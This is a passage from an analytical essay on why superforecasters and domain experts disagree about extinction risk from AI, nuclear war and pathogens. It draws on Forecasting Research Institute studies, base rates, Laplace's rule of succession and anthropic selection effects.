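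The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Like their answers about the next thousand years, this suggests that they were optimistic about the near future partly because they expected the danger to take longer to arrive.

### Looking for better questions

FRI also tried to find questions whose answers would change people's minds more. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of extinction risk from AI, and then for further events that would matter if the first ones happened. Eight superforecasters rated the resulting 75 questions by estimating how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts.

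The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, but these superforecasters would have learned almost nothing from the popular ones. The most informative new question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and people would fail to respond effectively. On average, it was only about 6% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The best question for 2030, on whether AI systems would do things like freeze many people's assets or keep them from voting, scored 3.6%.

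Superforecasters again found questions about concrete harm more useful than questions about alignment, while experts valued both. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether this difference came from forecasting skill or from scepticism, because all the experts were very worried and the superforecasters were fairly sceptical. But if the pattern is real, spending many more hours on alignment theory might do little to persuade superforecasters.

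### Was it enough time?

Lack of time is a weak explanation for the disagreement between participants in the 2023 study. The sceptics spent two working weeks on the subject, questioned specialists and could repeat most of the other side's case, yet their median estimate hardly changed. The worried group spent less than half as long, so the study is a weaker test of whether more time with sceptics would lower experts' estimates.

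Still, 80 hours is about 4% of a working year. Some AI-safety researchers have spent a decade on these questions, and they may have learned things that are hard to explain in a forum post. A few weeks of reading about surgery might teach someone the arguments for and against an operation, but it wouldn't give them a surgeon's sense of what usually goes wrong. The comparison is generous to the researchers, though, because surgeons see how their operations turn out, while researchers get no similar feedback on their estimates of extinction risk.

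A bigger problem is that FRI chose participants because they disagreed. The sceptics had already defended low estimates well in writing. The superforecasters Alexander had in mind, who had hardly thought about AI, might have been much easier to persuade. The study shows that committed sceptics and worriers are hard to persuade, but not how 80 hours would affect a superforecaster with no firm opinion.

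The sceptics' arguments did hardly any better at persuading the worried group than the worried group's did at persuading the sceptics. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the result counted heavily against the worried side. The reader argued that if an argument can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't strong enough to justify such an unusual conclusion, especially since the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their forecasts to 2% or 3%. But the sceptics were chosen from people who had already rejected that conclusion, which would make any argument for it look weak.

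A better test would randomly assign superforecasters who have thought little about AI to three groups. One would spend several months working with AI-safety researchers, another would spend the same time with well-informed sceptics, and the third would carry on as normal. Comparing the first two would show whether people respond to the arguments or just adopt the views of those around them. If forecasts typically changed by a factor of ten for unrelated reasons, about 20 people per group would usually be enough to detect an eightfold effect, the size of the gap in the XPT. AI experts could go through the same process, with some spending months with forecasters.

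Independent judges could also test more strictly how well sceptics and worried participants understand each other, by trying to tell each group's real essays from imitations written by the other. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest smaller groups, in-person meetings and a similar study of another disputed subject, which would show whether the stubbornness is specific to AI. Most of the short-term questions from 2023 will have answers by the end of 2030. FRI could then ask the same 22 people for new estimates and check whether they had changed their minds as they predicted.

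## How far do base rates explain the superforecasters' low estimates?

By the end of the 2023 study, the sceptics and the worried participants could summarise each other's arguments but still started from different presumptions. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, given that humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while worried participants thought it was the claim that people would go on surviving alongside something much smarter than they are.

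Superforecasters are known for starting from a base rate and then adjusting it for the case at hand. Suppose a team says it will write a school curriculum within two years. If three out of ten similar teams did so, a forecaster starts at 30%, however confident the team sounds, and might go up to 40% on learning that two of its members have done it before. Starting from the base rate is often called taking the outside view, while taking the inside view means starting from the team's own plan.

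If there are no comparable cases to count, a forecaster can use a status-quo prior, the assumption that things will continue much as they have. No technology has caused human extinction, so a base rate and a status-quo prior both give a very low probability that AI will.

### The case for starting there

People have often predicted that a technology would transform or wreck the world, and most of these predictions failed. One sceptic in the 2023 study cited Y2K, the fear that computers would break down when the year changed to 2000. This is an awkward example, because programmers spent years fixing the software beforehand. XPT teams mentioned forecasts of imminent AGI that hadn't come true, and one team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism".

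When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, one worried participant made the point more generally, saying that the case for extinction relies on several steps without direct evidence and on vague concepts such as "intelligence", and that arguments of this type are often wrong. This is a good reason to treat the case with caution, but it would be a stronger one if someone had counted how often such arguments fail.

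Extinction would also require several things to happen. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. Three sceptics in the 2023 study named the number of steps needed for extinction as their biggest disagreement with the other side.

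Another sceptic, whom the study calls Blake, was suspicious of predictions of extinction by 2100 because, on a geological timescale, predicting extinction within the lifetime of people already alive is like predicting that a car will crash between two particular mile markers. This argument is strong for dangers that are equally likely in any century, such as asteroid impacts, but much weaker for a danger that depends on a technology people are developing now.

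Status-quo forecasts have a good record on ordinary questions. On the XPT's short-run questions, a formula that predicted no change did as well as individual participants. There is less evidence about longer periods. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock and others on forecasts about world politics. It found that experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple base-rate extrapolation on at least some questions, although they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less.

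### Laplace's rule of succession

Humanity has never gone extinct, so dividing the number of extinctions by the number of years gives a probability of zero. That can't be right, because a thing can be possible without having happened yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula that avoids this problem. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

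(s + 1)/(n + 2)

If it has never happened, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m trials is

m/(n + m + 1)

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries, so the chance of extinction in the next century is 1/3,002, or about 0.03%. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, count only the past 100 centuries and get at most about 1%. Someone who thinks the real danger began with the atomic bomb might count only the 81 years since 1945. The chance of extinction in the 74 years to the end of 2100 is then 74/156, or about 47%.

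| Period counted | Years survived | Extinction within 100 years | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| The past 100 centuries | 10,000 | 1% | 0.7% |
| Since 1945 | 81 | 55% | 47% |

Two people could apply the same formula correctly and get estimates for 2100 that differ by a factor of up to about 1,900, whereas the experts' median in the XPT was only eight times the superforecasters'.

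The 0.03% figure is based on the assumption that the next century will be about as dangerous as each of the past 3,000 was, on average. That assumption is sensible for supervolcanoes but not for AI, because people had no machines of any kind in nearly all of those centuries.

The 47% depends on assuming that history before 1945 is irrelevant. It also depends on Laplace's rule, which treats every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any evidence comes in. With that starting point, someone using the rule in 1945 would have put the chance of human extinction at 50% within a year and over 99% by the end of 2100.

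This opening assumption hardly matters with 300,000 years of evidence, but it matters more than anything else with only 81. More generally, if the chance in the first year is a/(1 + a), the chance in the year after k safe years is a/(1 + a + k). Laplace's rule is the case where a is 1. Here is how the opening assumption affects the result after 81 safe years.

| Chance of extinction in the first year | Chance of extinction between now and 2100 |
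|---|---|
| 50% (Laplace's rule) | 47% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 1% | 0.65% |

A starting guess of about 4.5% leads to the AI experts' estimate of 3%, and one of about 0.6% leads to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. The 81 years of survival can't show which starting guess is better.

All these figures also cover extinction from any cause. AI powerful enough to kill everyone may not exist yet, so there may be no trials to count. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of extinction in the first one, whether a trial is a day or a century.

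### How low is the natural extinction rate?

A more careful estimate of the risk from nature comes from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They ask which yearly risks are too high to fit the fact that humanity is still here. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than this as well. Using the roughly two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared instead lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

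Over the 78 years from the XPT to 2100, the three upper limits come to about 0.6%, 0.09% and 0.009%, and the real risk may be far smaller. This method covers even natural dangers nobody has thought of, because our ancestors had to survive those as well.

But it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk since then. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that they can't offer a similar guarantee about threats our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. Critch and Krueger use the low natural rate as a reason to expect that human activity will be the cause if humanity goes extinct in the next century.

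A long record of survival can be badly misleading when something new arrives. For a large mammal species that had existed for a million years when people first reached its continent, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of extinction in the next thousand years at 0.1%, yet many such species died out after people arrived.

### Nobody can observe their own extinction

Humanity's record also calls for caution because, as *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out, observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. If a thousand planets had produced intelligent life and 999 of those species had died out, the remaining species would still have an unbroken record of survival.

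*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show how this can make past risks look too small, an error it calls anthropic overconfidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planet has a 50% chance of a huge catastrophe, and that intelligent life always appears without one but only a tenth of the time after one. Out of 100 planets, intelligent life appears on the 50 that avoid the catastrophe and on five of those that suffer it. Only five of the 55 planets with observers have a catastrophe in their past, so the observers would think the chance was about 9%.

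Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits, using four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In the simplest model, a single chance event, such as the emergence of language, gives a species that ability. Even if that event usually takes far longer than 200,000 years, the strictest limit rises by a factor of only about 1.2, and the others by a factor of less than two.

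The distortion is small because humanity's long history is still evidence against a high extinction rate. If species typically died out within a thousand years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and their scientists would look back on a history of about a thousand years. Humanity's history is hundreds of times as long.

The distortion is serious only if developing science takes a nearly fixed time, close to humanity's actual age. In that case no species could develop it early, so a long history would be no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because chance plays some part in almost every biological and cultural process. Their limits also fit the extinction rates of other mammals, whose disappearance people can observe.

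Observation selection therefore weakens the estimate of natural risk only a little, but it weakens the argument from failed predictions of doom more. Any past prediction of human extinction that people can look back on must have failed, even if it was well founded. Predictions of smaller disasters are a fairer test because people survive to check them.

### The other side's reference classes

The worried participants in the 2023 study also cited historical precedents. Less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came, and as other human species did. If AI far more capable than people belongs in this reference class, humanity's prospects are poor.

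The participant who found this record less bleak than expected lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 22.9% to 17.5%.

One sceptic compared humanity's position to that of ants, which people mostly leave alone, and Blake noted that no society has tried to hunt down every cockroach. The base rate therefore depends on which species a forecaster counts, and is high for mammoths and Neanderthals but low for insects. It is also unclear whether either comparison applies to AI, since animals compete for food and territory, while AI systems need electricity and computer chips.

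A worried participant called Wesley used a thought experiment to argue that humanity's long survival shouldn't count for much. If aliens far more intelligent than humans arrived on Earth, and oxygen were poisonous to them, hardly anyone would forecast humanity's future from its past 300,000 years. Wesley thought people should argue about whether AI is like these aliens rather than how long humanity has lasted.

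Participants also named the Industrial Revolution and the effect of earlier technologies on economic growth as reference classes. Wesley thought that when different classes give such different starting figures, nobody should be extremely confident in one of them. This counts against an estimate of one in a billion and against near certainty of extinction, but much less against 0.38%.

### What does "outside view" mean?

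The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a review of the Good Judgment Project's methods for AI Impacts, at first thought people should use the outside view much more. He later thought the term did more harm than good, because it had become a label for too many things. It originally meant reference-class forecasting, but by 2021 he had also heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting ideas that sound weird.

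Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term "outside view" still involved a reference class. He worried that people were trusting the other methods because reference classes had a good reputation. A superforecaster who says that human extinction from AI is unlikely "on the outside view" might have counted past cases, or might just think the idea sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo thinks all these methods can be helpful, but wants people to say which one they mean.

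One reply to Kokotajlo suggested a test for whether a forecaster is really using a reference class. If the new case differs from the past cases more than the past cases differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy instead. The research in favour of base rates mostly concerns predictions that pass this test, such as predicting how late someone will buy this year's Christmas presents from how late they bought them in previous years.

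Neither side has a reference class that closely matches AI. Superforecasters compare AI to earlier technologies, which couldn't make plans of their own, while AI experts compare it to species that displaced others, which were animals that ate, bred and hunted. Both sides are therefore reasoning by analogy, and the evidence that base rates work well elsewhere gives little support to the superforecasters' estimates.

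Another reader disagreed with Kokotajlo's advice, arguing that most people still pay too little attention to the outside view. If they gave it up, they might replace it with something worse, such as a detailed story about the future. The XPT's superforecasters could fairly criticize some of the arguments for extinction on the same grounds.

### Did the groups really reason this way?

There is good evidence that many sceptics relied on base rates. One XPT team wrote that killing nearly everyone would be so hard that it was very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate." In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the sceptics in the 2023 study were "anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, though he didn't mean the word as a criticism. The worried group expected faster, more abrupt change, and started from the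 extinctions of other species that followed the arrival of humans.

Some of the XPT's more worried forecasters also argued from history, but they assumed that a trend would continue, not that present conditions would. They looked at how much data processing had improved over the previous 78 years, the same length as the forecast period, and argued that even a fraction of that improvement would make computers far more powerful within a couple of decades.

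The two groups' economic forecasts fit this pattern. In the XPT, AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Yet their forecasts for when AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers were only 12 years apart (2038 for experts and 2050 for superforecasters). In the 2023 study, the median chance of such growth by 2070 was 43% among worried participants and 2% among sceptics, and the highest estimate from a sceptic was below the lowest from a worried participant.

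The world economy has never grown anywhere near that fast, so a forecaster who relies on the past will give such growth a low probability. Superforecasters may also have given low figures because they expected regulation to slow the spread of AI, as Karger suggested.

A video call between Blake and Wesley shows how a status-quo prior can keep an estimate low even when someone accepts much of the argument for danger. Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand, but also said that AI able to cause extinction might well arrive, that existing safeguards didn't look sufficient, and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how those views led to an estimate of one in a thousand.

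The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving most of the probability for the many outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said this might be fair. Wesley then asked why humans should be fine in nearly all of those. Blake thought a specific disaster was unlikely because the world is complicated, but Wesley replied that survival was also a specific outcome and that complexity was no reason to expect it. Wesley thought this difference in starting points accounted for most of their disagreement.

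Still, base rates can't be the whole explanation. If the superforecasters started from humanity's record, they moved well above it. Their median of 0.38% is more than ten times the 0.03% that comes from humanity's whole history, and they put the risk of extinction from AI roughly a hundred times as high as the risk from natural causes.

Their answers also varied too much for them all to have used the same base rate. The lowest non-zero estimate was about one in 100 billion, which is millions of times lower than the figure Laplace's rule gives for the whole history of *Homo sapiens*. Whoever gave that estimate was relying on something other than humanity's record, perhaps a conviction that AI could never cause human extinction.

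We can't tell from the final forecasts whether the two groups started from different figures or made different adjustments. Suppose everyone had started at 0.026%, which is Laplace's estimate for the 78 years from 2022. To reach 0.38%, superforecasters would have needed evidence about 15 times as likely if extinction was coming as if it wasn't. The experts would have needed evidence about 120 times as likely to reach 3%. The experts could also have started eight times higher and adjusted by the same factor as the superforecasters. Both groups' written explanations include reasoning about starting figures and about adjustments, but few participants seem to have written down a starting figure.

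### Has AI progress discredited the status-quo prior?

In 2022, both superforecasters and experts underestimated how quickly AI would do well on difficult tests, but the superforecasters did so by more. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, while the experts expected $65 million. Karger expected both figures to prove too low.

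These errors are evidence against a status-quo prior about AI progress, because they all went in the same direction and some people had warned that the past would be a poor guide in this field. By 2026 the superforecasters had largely abandoned that prior, since they expected AGI about as soon as the experts did.

The extinction forecasts rest on other assumptions too. A sceptic may expect institutions to adapt, companies to adopt AI slowly and people to be very hard to wipe out. An AI's high score on a mathematics test has little bearing on any of these. AI improved quickly from 2023 to 2025, for example, but world output grew by far less than 15% in each of those years.

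Karger's results also suggest that benchmarks are a poor guide to views about extinction. Even among experts, those who expected spending on AI training to grow faster didn't disagree much about the risk with those who expected slower growth. He thought it was wishful thinking to expect short-run questions to show within two years which side was right.

But superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are relevant to their estimates of extinction risk. Suppose one of them had thought in 2022 that AI was 90% likely to follow the pattern of earlier technologies, with a 0.1% risk of extinction, and 10% likely to break it, with a 3% risk. The overall estimate would have been 0.39%. If the progress since then was three times as likely in a world where AI breaks the pattern, the chance that it does rises to 25% and the overall estimate to about 0.8%.

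These numbers are invented, but the result is probably about right for someone who reasons this way. The surprises should roughly double the estimate, leaving it well short of 3%. To raise it much further, the superforecaster would need evidence about what happens after AI breaks the pattern, such as whether people can keep control of it.

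## Does the same gap appear for nuclear, biological and climate risk?

If superforecasters gave AI extinction a low probability because they rely on base rates, the same habit should have lowered their estimates of extinction from nuclear war and pandemics, since neither has ever wiped out humanity. Selection should also produce a gap in other fields, because people who worry about nuclear weapons, for example, are more likely to make a career of studying them. If the experts in every field gave higher estimates than the superforecasters by about the same factor, the main cause is probably common to all the fields. If only the AI experts did, the cause is more likely to be specific to AI, such as technical knowledge that outsiders lack.

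The table compares the XPT's median forecasts for 2100. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's post on nuclear risk, and the pathogen figures come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* by Williams.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in that field | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 8 |
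| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.48 | 7 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | 0.99 | 100 |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.008 | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 4 | 2 |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | 2.2 | 4 |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% | −0.15 | 0.9 |

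Measured in percentage points, the gap between superforecasters and experts is more than twice as large for AI as for any other risk, for both extinction and catastrophe. Measured as a ratio, the gap for catastrophe is still largest for AI, but for extinction the nuclear ratio is almost the same and the ratio for engineered pathogens is far larger.

The gap between experts and superforecasters is similar for AI and nuclear weapons only in the forecasts for 2100. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' median for AI risk was 200 times the superforecasters', while the nuclear experts' median for nuclear risk was 20 times theirs. For 2050, the ratios were 37 and 12. Nuclear weapons already exist, whereas AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

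The groups also ranked the risks differently, so the gap between them isn't the same multiple for every risk. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century, but the AI experts' median for AI was higher than the nuclear experts' median for nuclear weapons. For extinction, superforecasters put the risk from nuclear weapons about seven times as high as the risk from engineered pathogens, while the specialists' medians put engineered pathogens nearly twice as high as nuclear weapons.

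The figures for pathogens are the least reliable in the table. FRI's funders worried that debating how a pathogen could kill everyone might produce ideas useful to someone building a weapon, so FRI asked those questions only in surveys before and after the main tournament, where participants didn't give reasons. Fourteen biological experts completed the first survey. The medians in the table come from the second, which only seven completed. With seven people, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the lowest answer to the highest.

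The ratio also seems to have been much less than a hundredfold at the start. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell by about a factor of ten, while the experts' median rose slightly. The experts' median may have risen only because of which seven experts dropped out.

### Climate change

FRI recruited climate experts too, but it didn't ask anyone how likely climate change was to cause extinction or a catastrophe. Among human-made dangers, it asked such questions only about AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. The XPT's climate questions were shorter-term. The experts were more hopeful than the superforecasters about hydrogen prices and carbon removal, which is weak evidence against the idea that experts are more pessimistic about everything.

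The superforecasters' other answers suggest that they didn't expect climate change to cause many catastrophes in the XPT's sense. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 8%, and their median for catastrophe from any cause was 9.05%. Medians for separate questions don't have to add up, so the difference of about one percentage point isn't an estimate of the risk from climate change. The definition also fits climate change badly, since a tenth of humanity would have to die within five years. These figures don't show whether climate experts would have given higher estimates than superforecasters.

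### Similar ratios with different causes

The ratios for AI and nuclear extinction are almost equal, but the groups seem to have disagreed about different things. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' median for extinction is about 2% of their median for catastrophe, and the nuclear experts' is about 7%. The table shows each extinction ratio as the product of two ratios, one for disagreement about whether a catastrophe would happen and one for disagreement about whether it would go on to kill nearly everyone.

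| Risk | Ratio for catastrophe | Ratio for the share ending in extinction | Ratio for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.8 | 27 | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

Nearly all the disagreement about AI is over whether a catastrophe would happen at all, while most of the disagreement about nuclear, biological and climate risk is over what would happen to the survivors.

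The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the gap over nuclear risk may come from disagreement about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. Some XPT participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Nobody has been able to test the models of nuclear winter, which rely partly on volcanic eruptions as a stand-in for burning cities. One team also noted that most of the research seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control, but couldn't tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the models had led to the campaigning.

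A general explanation for the gap therefore has to account for why experts were more worried about survivors in three fields and about the initial disaster in the fourth. The percentage format could explain part of the pattern. If it led experts to overstate tiny probabilities, the ratio would be largest for the least likely events. But the biological experts gave 0.01% for extinction from a natural pathogen, so most of them were willing to use very small numbers.

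### Did superforecasters just follow base rates?

Superforecasters and experts were closest on events with some precedent. For a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 4% and the nuclear experts' was 4.5%, though only four nuclear experts answered. The superforecasters and experts also nearly agreed about a catastrophe from a natural pathogen. We would expect this pattern if the gap came from how people reason when they have few past cases to go on.

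Even for nuclear weapons, participants disagreed about the base rate. Most said zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether the two bombings count separately. Some looked at near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and estimated how likely each had been to end in war. One team found that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

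Epidemics are a better test of how closely superforecasters follow base rates, because the historical rate implies a high risk. Williams reports that teams most often estimated a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year for natural epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. If that rate continued, the chance of such an epidemic by 2100 would be 20% to 24%. The median forecast was 8.14% among biological experts and 3.63% among superforecasters.

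Both groups gave estimates well below the historical base rate, most often because they expected modern medicine and other technology to help, and the superforecasters' estimates were the lower of the two. Following the base rate would have raised their estimates, so reliance on base rates can't be the whole reason superforecasters give lower ones. Greater confidence among superforecasters that people will deal with new dangers in time would fit both these answers and their answers about AI.

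### Engineered pathogens

Experts saw more risk from engineered pathogens than superforecasters did, but almost all of the difference was in the years before 2050. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the XPT's median forecasts for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity into yearly risks.

| Yearly risk from an engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | Biological experts |
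|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.06% | 0.35% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The forecasts of superforecasters and biological experts imply about the same annual risk of a biological catastrophe after 2050. The biological experts may have expected defences to catch up with engineered pathogens by the middle of the century. People who had already given a fairly high figure for 2050 may also have been reluctant to go much higher for 2100. For a catastrophe caused by AI, superforecasters' forecasts imply a risk of about 0.03% a year between 2050 and 2100, while AI experts' forecasts imply 0.15%, about five times as high.

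The biological experts were more worried than the superforecasters about only some of the events that might lead to such a disaster. They expected 0.5 laboratory leaks that killed at least 1,000 people by 2050, slightly fewer than the superforecasters' 0.68. (The leak counts can be fractions because a panel would judge how likely each outbreak was to have come from a laboratory.) The experts expected more attacks with biological weapons that killed at least 1,000 people, 3.4 compared with 2. But for attacks that killed at least 100,000, the experts' medians were zero, while the superforecasters' added up to about 0.19.

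It is hard to reconcile expecting no attack on that scale with the median biological expert's 8% chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 80 million people by 2050. The questions about attacks were optional, so the two sets of forecasts may come from different people. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster. Williams also suggests that the experts may have had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. In that case, some of the gap on engineered pathogens would reflect disagreement about AI.

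### Experts outside their own fields

The Forecasting Research Institute says participants' estimates of the different risks were highly correlated, which suggests that part of the gap on AI comes from something that affects all of a person's estimates. The nuclear forecasts give a rough idea of how large that part is, because every participant made them, including experts who don't work on nuclear weapons.

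| Nuclear risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | General experts on existential risk | Experts in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 7.24% | 8% |
| Extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.7% | 0.19% |

The 45 experts in other fields, probably more than half of whom worked on AI, gave the same median probability of a nuclear catastrophe as the nuclear experts, which was twice the superforecasters' median. Specialist knowledge of nuclear weapons therefore isn't needed to explain that gap. For nuclear extinction, the median for experts in other fields was 2.6 times the superforecasters', while the nuclear experts' was 7.4 times. Nuclear experts may know something that makes extinction look more likely, or people who believe in nuclear winter may be more likely to become nuclear experts.

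If the tendency that raised these outsiders' nuclear estimates also raised the AI experts' estimates of AI risk by the same factors, it would account for a factor of 2 in the 5.6-fold gap for catastrophe and 2.6 in the 7.9-fold gap for extinction. Causes specific to AI would account for the remaining factor of about three in each case.

This is only a rough estimate, and the correlation may not come from a general tendency to worry. An AI expert who fears that AI will destabilise relations between nuclear powers, or launch the weapons itself, has a reason to give a higher figure for nuclear war. Worry about AI would then be raising the expert's estimates of the other risks.

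It would be more informative to know how experts in other fields rate the risk of extinction from AI. If nuclear and climate experts also put it near 3%, technical knowledge of AI could hardly be the reason the AI experts did. Hadshar compares superforecasters only with AI experts, but the 80 experts' answers about extinction from any cause offer some indirect evidence. Their median was 6%, so at least half of them gave 6% or more. Only 32 of the 80 were AI experts, and about half of those 32 put AI extinction at 3% or less, so many of the high answers probably came from people in other fields. The specialists' own medians for extinction from nuclear weapons and from pathogens add up to less than 2%, which suggests that many of the people in other fields who gave high answers were also worried about AI.

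FRI recruited the experts in every field through the same process, which drew heavily on the effective altruism movement. A similar gap in two fields could therefore mean that FRI recruited similar people for both, which makes it weaker evidence about nuclear or AI experts in general. But the experts didn't all copy the movement's best-known estimates. The AI and biological experts' estimates were about a third of those in Toby Ord's book, whereas the nuclear experts' 0.55% for extinction was more than five times Ord's 0.1% for a nuclear existential catastrophe, even though that category is broader than extinction.

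Individual participants also disagreed unusually widely about AI. The 95th percentile of all participants' estimates was 489,000 times the 5th percentile for extinction from AI, compared with 5,760 times for nuclear extinction. These ratios exclude answers of zero and use forecasts for 2100 converted into yearly risks. A sevenfold or eightfold gap between two medians is therefore a larger part of the overall disagreement about nuclear weapons than of the disagreement about AI.

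### The 2024 nuclear survey

In 2024 FRI worked with the Open Nuclear Network, a nonprofit that tries to reduce nuclear risk, to survey nuclear experts and superforecasters on the probability that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. That ratio of five is much larger than the XPT's ratio of two for a nuclear catastrophe and close to its ratio for AI.

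The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with their answers in the XPT, where the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance of nuclear weapons killing more than 800 million people by 2050. Any war that deadly would also kill more than 10 million, and the XPT's deadline was only five years later, so the 2024 figure should have been higher. The experts' figure was higher for the less deadly event, at 5% compared with 3.4% in the XPT.

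The superforecasters in 2024 were a different group, and world events may also have changed people's minds. But if two panels of superforecasters can differ this much, the difference between a ratio of five for nuclear weapons and six or eight for AI probably doesn't mean much.

### AI-enabled biological risk

In the first of two later studies of biological risk, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The superforecasters' results were similar, according to the Forecasting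 Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

Both groups also underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists on the test. Most participants expected this to happen only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks. The gap may have been so small partly because this recruitment was broader, and partly because the question was about a much smaller and nearer event than extinction. A hundred thousand deaths would be about one in every 80,000 people worldwide. The XPT's biological experts and superforecasters had also been fairly close on some smaller events, though they differed a hundredfold on extinction. Similarly, LEAP's superforecasters were more pessimistic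 than its experts about smaller AI disasters.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues looked at how forecasters responded to new evidence. They surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Some novices had access to language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

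| Share of novices who completed the three main tasks | Superforecasters' median forecast | Virologists' median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, overestimated the novices by the most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner. But each group was so small that the differences could be due to chance.

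Before seeing how the novices had done in the trial, the median forecaster across all three groups gave a 0.3% chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked how various results from a future trial would change the risk, the answers covered a much narrower range than they had the first time. The trial results may have made the answers more similar, but participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, and some may simply have moved towards the middle.

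## Whose estimate deserves more weight?

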